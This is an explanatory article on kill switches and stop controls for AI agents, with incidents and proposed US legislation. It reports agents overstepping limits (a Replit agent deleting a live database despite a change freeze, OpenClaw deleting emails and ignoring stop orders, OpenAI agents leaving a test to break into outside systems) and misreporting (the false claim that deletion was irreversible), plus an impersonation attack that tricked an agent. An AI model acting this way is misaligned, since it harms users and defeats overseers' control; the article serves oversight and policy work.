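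In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly replied that this was impossible. Replit keeps checkpoints, which are saved copies of earlier states, and the data was restored from them. A Replit spokesman, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer and that the company had since made the agent search Replit's documentation before answering such questions.

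The instruction to freeze changes failed because nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent had access to the live database, so it could still delete data. A gate on destructive commands, or a test copy for the agent to work on, could have protected the live database. Replit announced afterwards that it would separate test databases from live ones.

The agent's false claim that the deletion was irreversible could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database by hand and let the checkpoints expire, making a recoverable loss permanent. The mistake also matters for the escalation rule, because the agent misjudged reversibility even when asked directly, after the event and with documentation available. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to check the backup system or ask whoever runs it whether an action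 can be reversed.

### A stop button out of reach

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to wait for her approval. By her account, it began deleting messages without asking. She sent it several orders to stop from her phone, but it kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there. She thought the inbox was so large that the software had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction.

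Yue noticed the problem at once and had both the authority and a strong desire to stop the agent, but her only working control was in another room. The orders she sent from her phone failed because the model received them as more text. A switch that cut off the agent's access to her email would have worked however the model responded to her messages. Naming a person to stop an agent achieves very little unless that person can quickly reach a control that works.

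Perez found the same gap in his incident data, where agentic systems mostly lacked a technical way to be stopped, rather than a person with the authority to stop them. A company that gives its agents access to money may therefore need to build an off switch before deciding who should control it.

Switching off an agent does not undo the actions it has already completed. If the wholesaler's agent sends a payment every two seconds and the finance manager needs five minutes to reach the switch, 150 payments will have gone out by then. Withdrawing the agent's key prevents further payments, but the bank already has the earlier instructions and will carry them out. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells software for reversing agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

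Limiting how often the agent can make payments would help more than getting the manager to respond faster. If the harness allows one payment every five minutes, she would arrive after one or two payments. In IT Brew's article on kill switches, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that agents don't "operate in perpetuity". Expiring credentials are a useful backstop if nobody notices the fault, but this agent could still make 300 payments with credentials that last ten minutes.

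### Several companies hold the switch

The finance manager controls only part of what the agent depends on. Her company runs the harness, another company developed and runs the model, and a third may own the servers.

| Who | What it can stop | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The model's replies, for one customer or for all | A script the agent has already started |
| The wholesaler | The harness, and the agent's access to email, records and the bank | Payments the bank has accepted |
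| The cloud company | The servers the agent runs on | Anything the agent started on other companies' servers |
| The bank | A payment, until it is final | Everything else the agent is doing |

Perez argues that the law should require a way to stop the activity at each of these places, because stopping it in one can leave it running in another. He would also let the authorities order the companies that run the infrastructure to interrupt it. The cloud company's switch is the least precise of the four, since the company may not know which of a customer's programs is at fault.

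A halt by one company can also surprise the others. If the wholesaler's agent had been using one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 to comply with a US government order, it might have stopped halfway through a payment file without anyone at the wholesaler deciding to stop it. The harness needs a rule for this, such as finishing the payment in progress, holding the rest and alerting the finance manager.

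During the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it couldn't stop OpenAI's agents or call someone who could, because it didn't yet know whose agents they were. A company that lets its agents contact outside systems should make the agents easy to identify and publish a phone number that someone answers day and night.

### An order from an impostor

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes two weeks of experiments in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that could use email, chat and files. One researcher impersonated an agent's owner by using the owner's display name. In the channel where the agent could already identify its owner, it detected that the account's identification number was different and refused his requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent relied on the name and did everything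 he asked.

The agent had the information it needed the first time but didn't use it the second time. An ordinary program would have compared the identification numbers in both channels. The wholesaler should therefore send stop orders through a system that checks who is giving them, and give the model no role in the decision.

But strict checks take time. If the finance manager needs thirty seconds to enter codes, an agent that pays every two seconds will send fifteen more payments in that time. The wholesaler can require less proof for commands that do less harm. Any logged-in employee could pause the agent with one click, since a false pause causes at most an hour's delay. Deleting files, transferring control or restarting the agent would require the finance manager and a second person. The stop was probably the least damaging thing the impostor obtained in Shapira's experiment.

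### Official advice and stand-down drills

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on agents in May 2026, summarising a longer document that it wrote with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The longer document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), suggests that organisations first consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC warned that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review, and advised that before deploying an agent, organisations should decide who can stop it.

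After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". On 20 August the agency issued interim advice, which will eventually be replaced by formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency is calling for named responsibility, short-lived credentials and human oversight. Organisations should always run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what the agents can communicate with. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should also make it easy for outsiders to trace an agent's activity back to them, and be able to "pull the plug" immediately.

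In the same article, Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a company that sells security software, compares deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends. He argues that someone has to be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting". The wholesaler therefore needs a rota if the agent runs at night, or it can run the agent only while the finance manager is at work. The second option is cheaper, and few suppliers need to be paid overnight.

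A stand-down drill tests whether an agent can be shut down. Homeland Security Newswire describes it as telling an agent to stop, then confirming that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. Organisations should run the drill while several agents work together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. In the July incident, many of OpenAI's agents that were meant to work separately acted together.

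The wholesaler could run three agents on a copy of its systems, one reading invoices, one preparing payments and one emailing suppliers. The organiser orders a halt without warning and records the time of each agent's last action. She then tries the agents' old keys, looks for tasks they scheduled for later, and checks whether one agent has restarted another. If the last payment request comes 40 seconds after the halt order, and the agents send one every two seconds, the wholesaler has to plan for about 20 payments it can't prevent.

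The article would give agents no access to real systems until they pass a drill on a full copy of them. That rule is sensible for a power station, but a small company may not be able to afford a full copy. It can instead start by giving an agent read-only access, then allow it to make payments after a successful drill.

### Government orders to shut down

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the federal government its own kill switch for AI. The bill has been before the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 since 23 July, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists it as in committee.

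The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The government could adjust both definitions. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting two other officials and determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown order, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

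A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day, so a company at the revenue threshold could owe a year's revenue after 25 days.

These provisions specify several things that the EU AI Act does not, including who may order a stop and what happens when nobody responds. The company must also preserve the model and its records and confirm that it has carried out the order, and the government must verify compliance. But the bill sets no conditions for restarting, and it doesn't require the company to name the employee who would receive the Secretary's call.

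The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Its definition of a serious incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Congress would do better to settle this in the text than to leave it to lawyers during an emergency.

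Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the "AI kill switch" bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu said in an interview that the most advanced models "are already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Moran presents the bill as compatible with progress, and said when they introduced it that AI will keep advancing "and it should" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

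Critics doubt that a shutdown would be safe or even possible. It could disrupt critical services that depend on a model, as IT Brew points out, and an agent able to escape its limits might also disable the switch. The bill requires the government to consider the risk of disruption and allows milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to an older version. It also makes tampering with a shutdown grounds for an emergency order, but such an order would be of little use if the tampering had already succeeded.

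Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. That is a strong argument against a single switch for all AI, but the bill would only require each large company to be able to stop its own systems. His objection is stronger for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

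Anthropic objected to the June order on procedural grounds. The government had cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding, and Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known. According to Perez, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The bill would provide a statute, a right of appeal and a report to Congress, but it wouldn't require the Secretary to show the company the evidence before an order took effect.

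A Senate bill announced in September, the AI Emergency Button Act, also proposes a way to shut systems down. The California governor's panel recommends giving state officials their own shutdown power. Supporters of state action can argue that Congress may take years to act. But if both governments had this power, a company could receive a federal order to slow a model down and a Californian order to switch it off. Its staff would have to confirm within minutes that both orders were genuine and decide which to obey.
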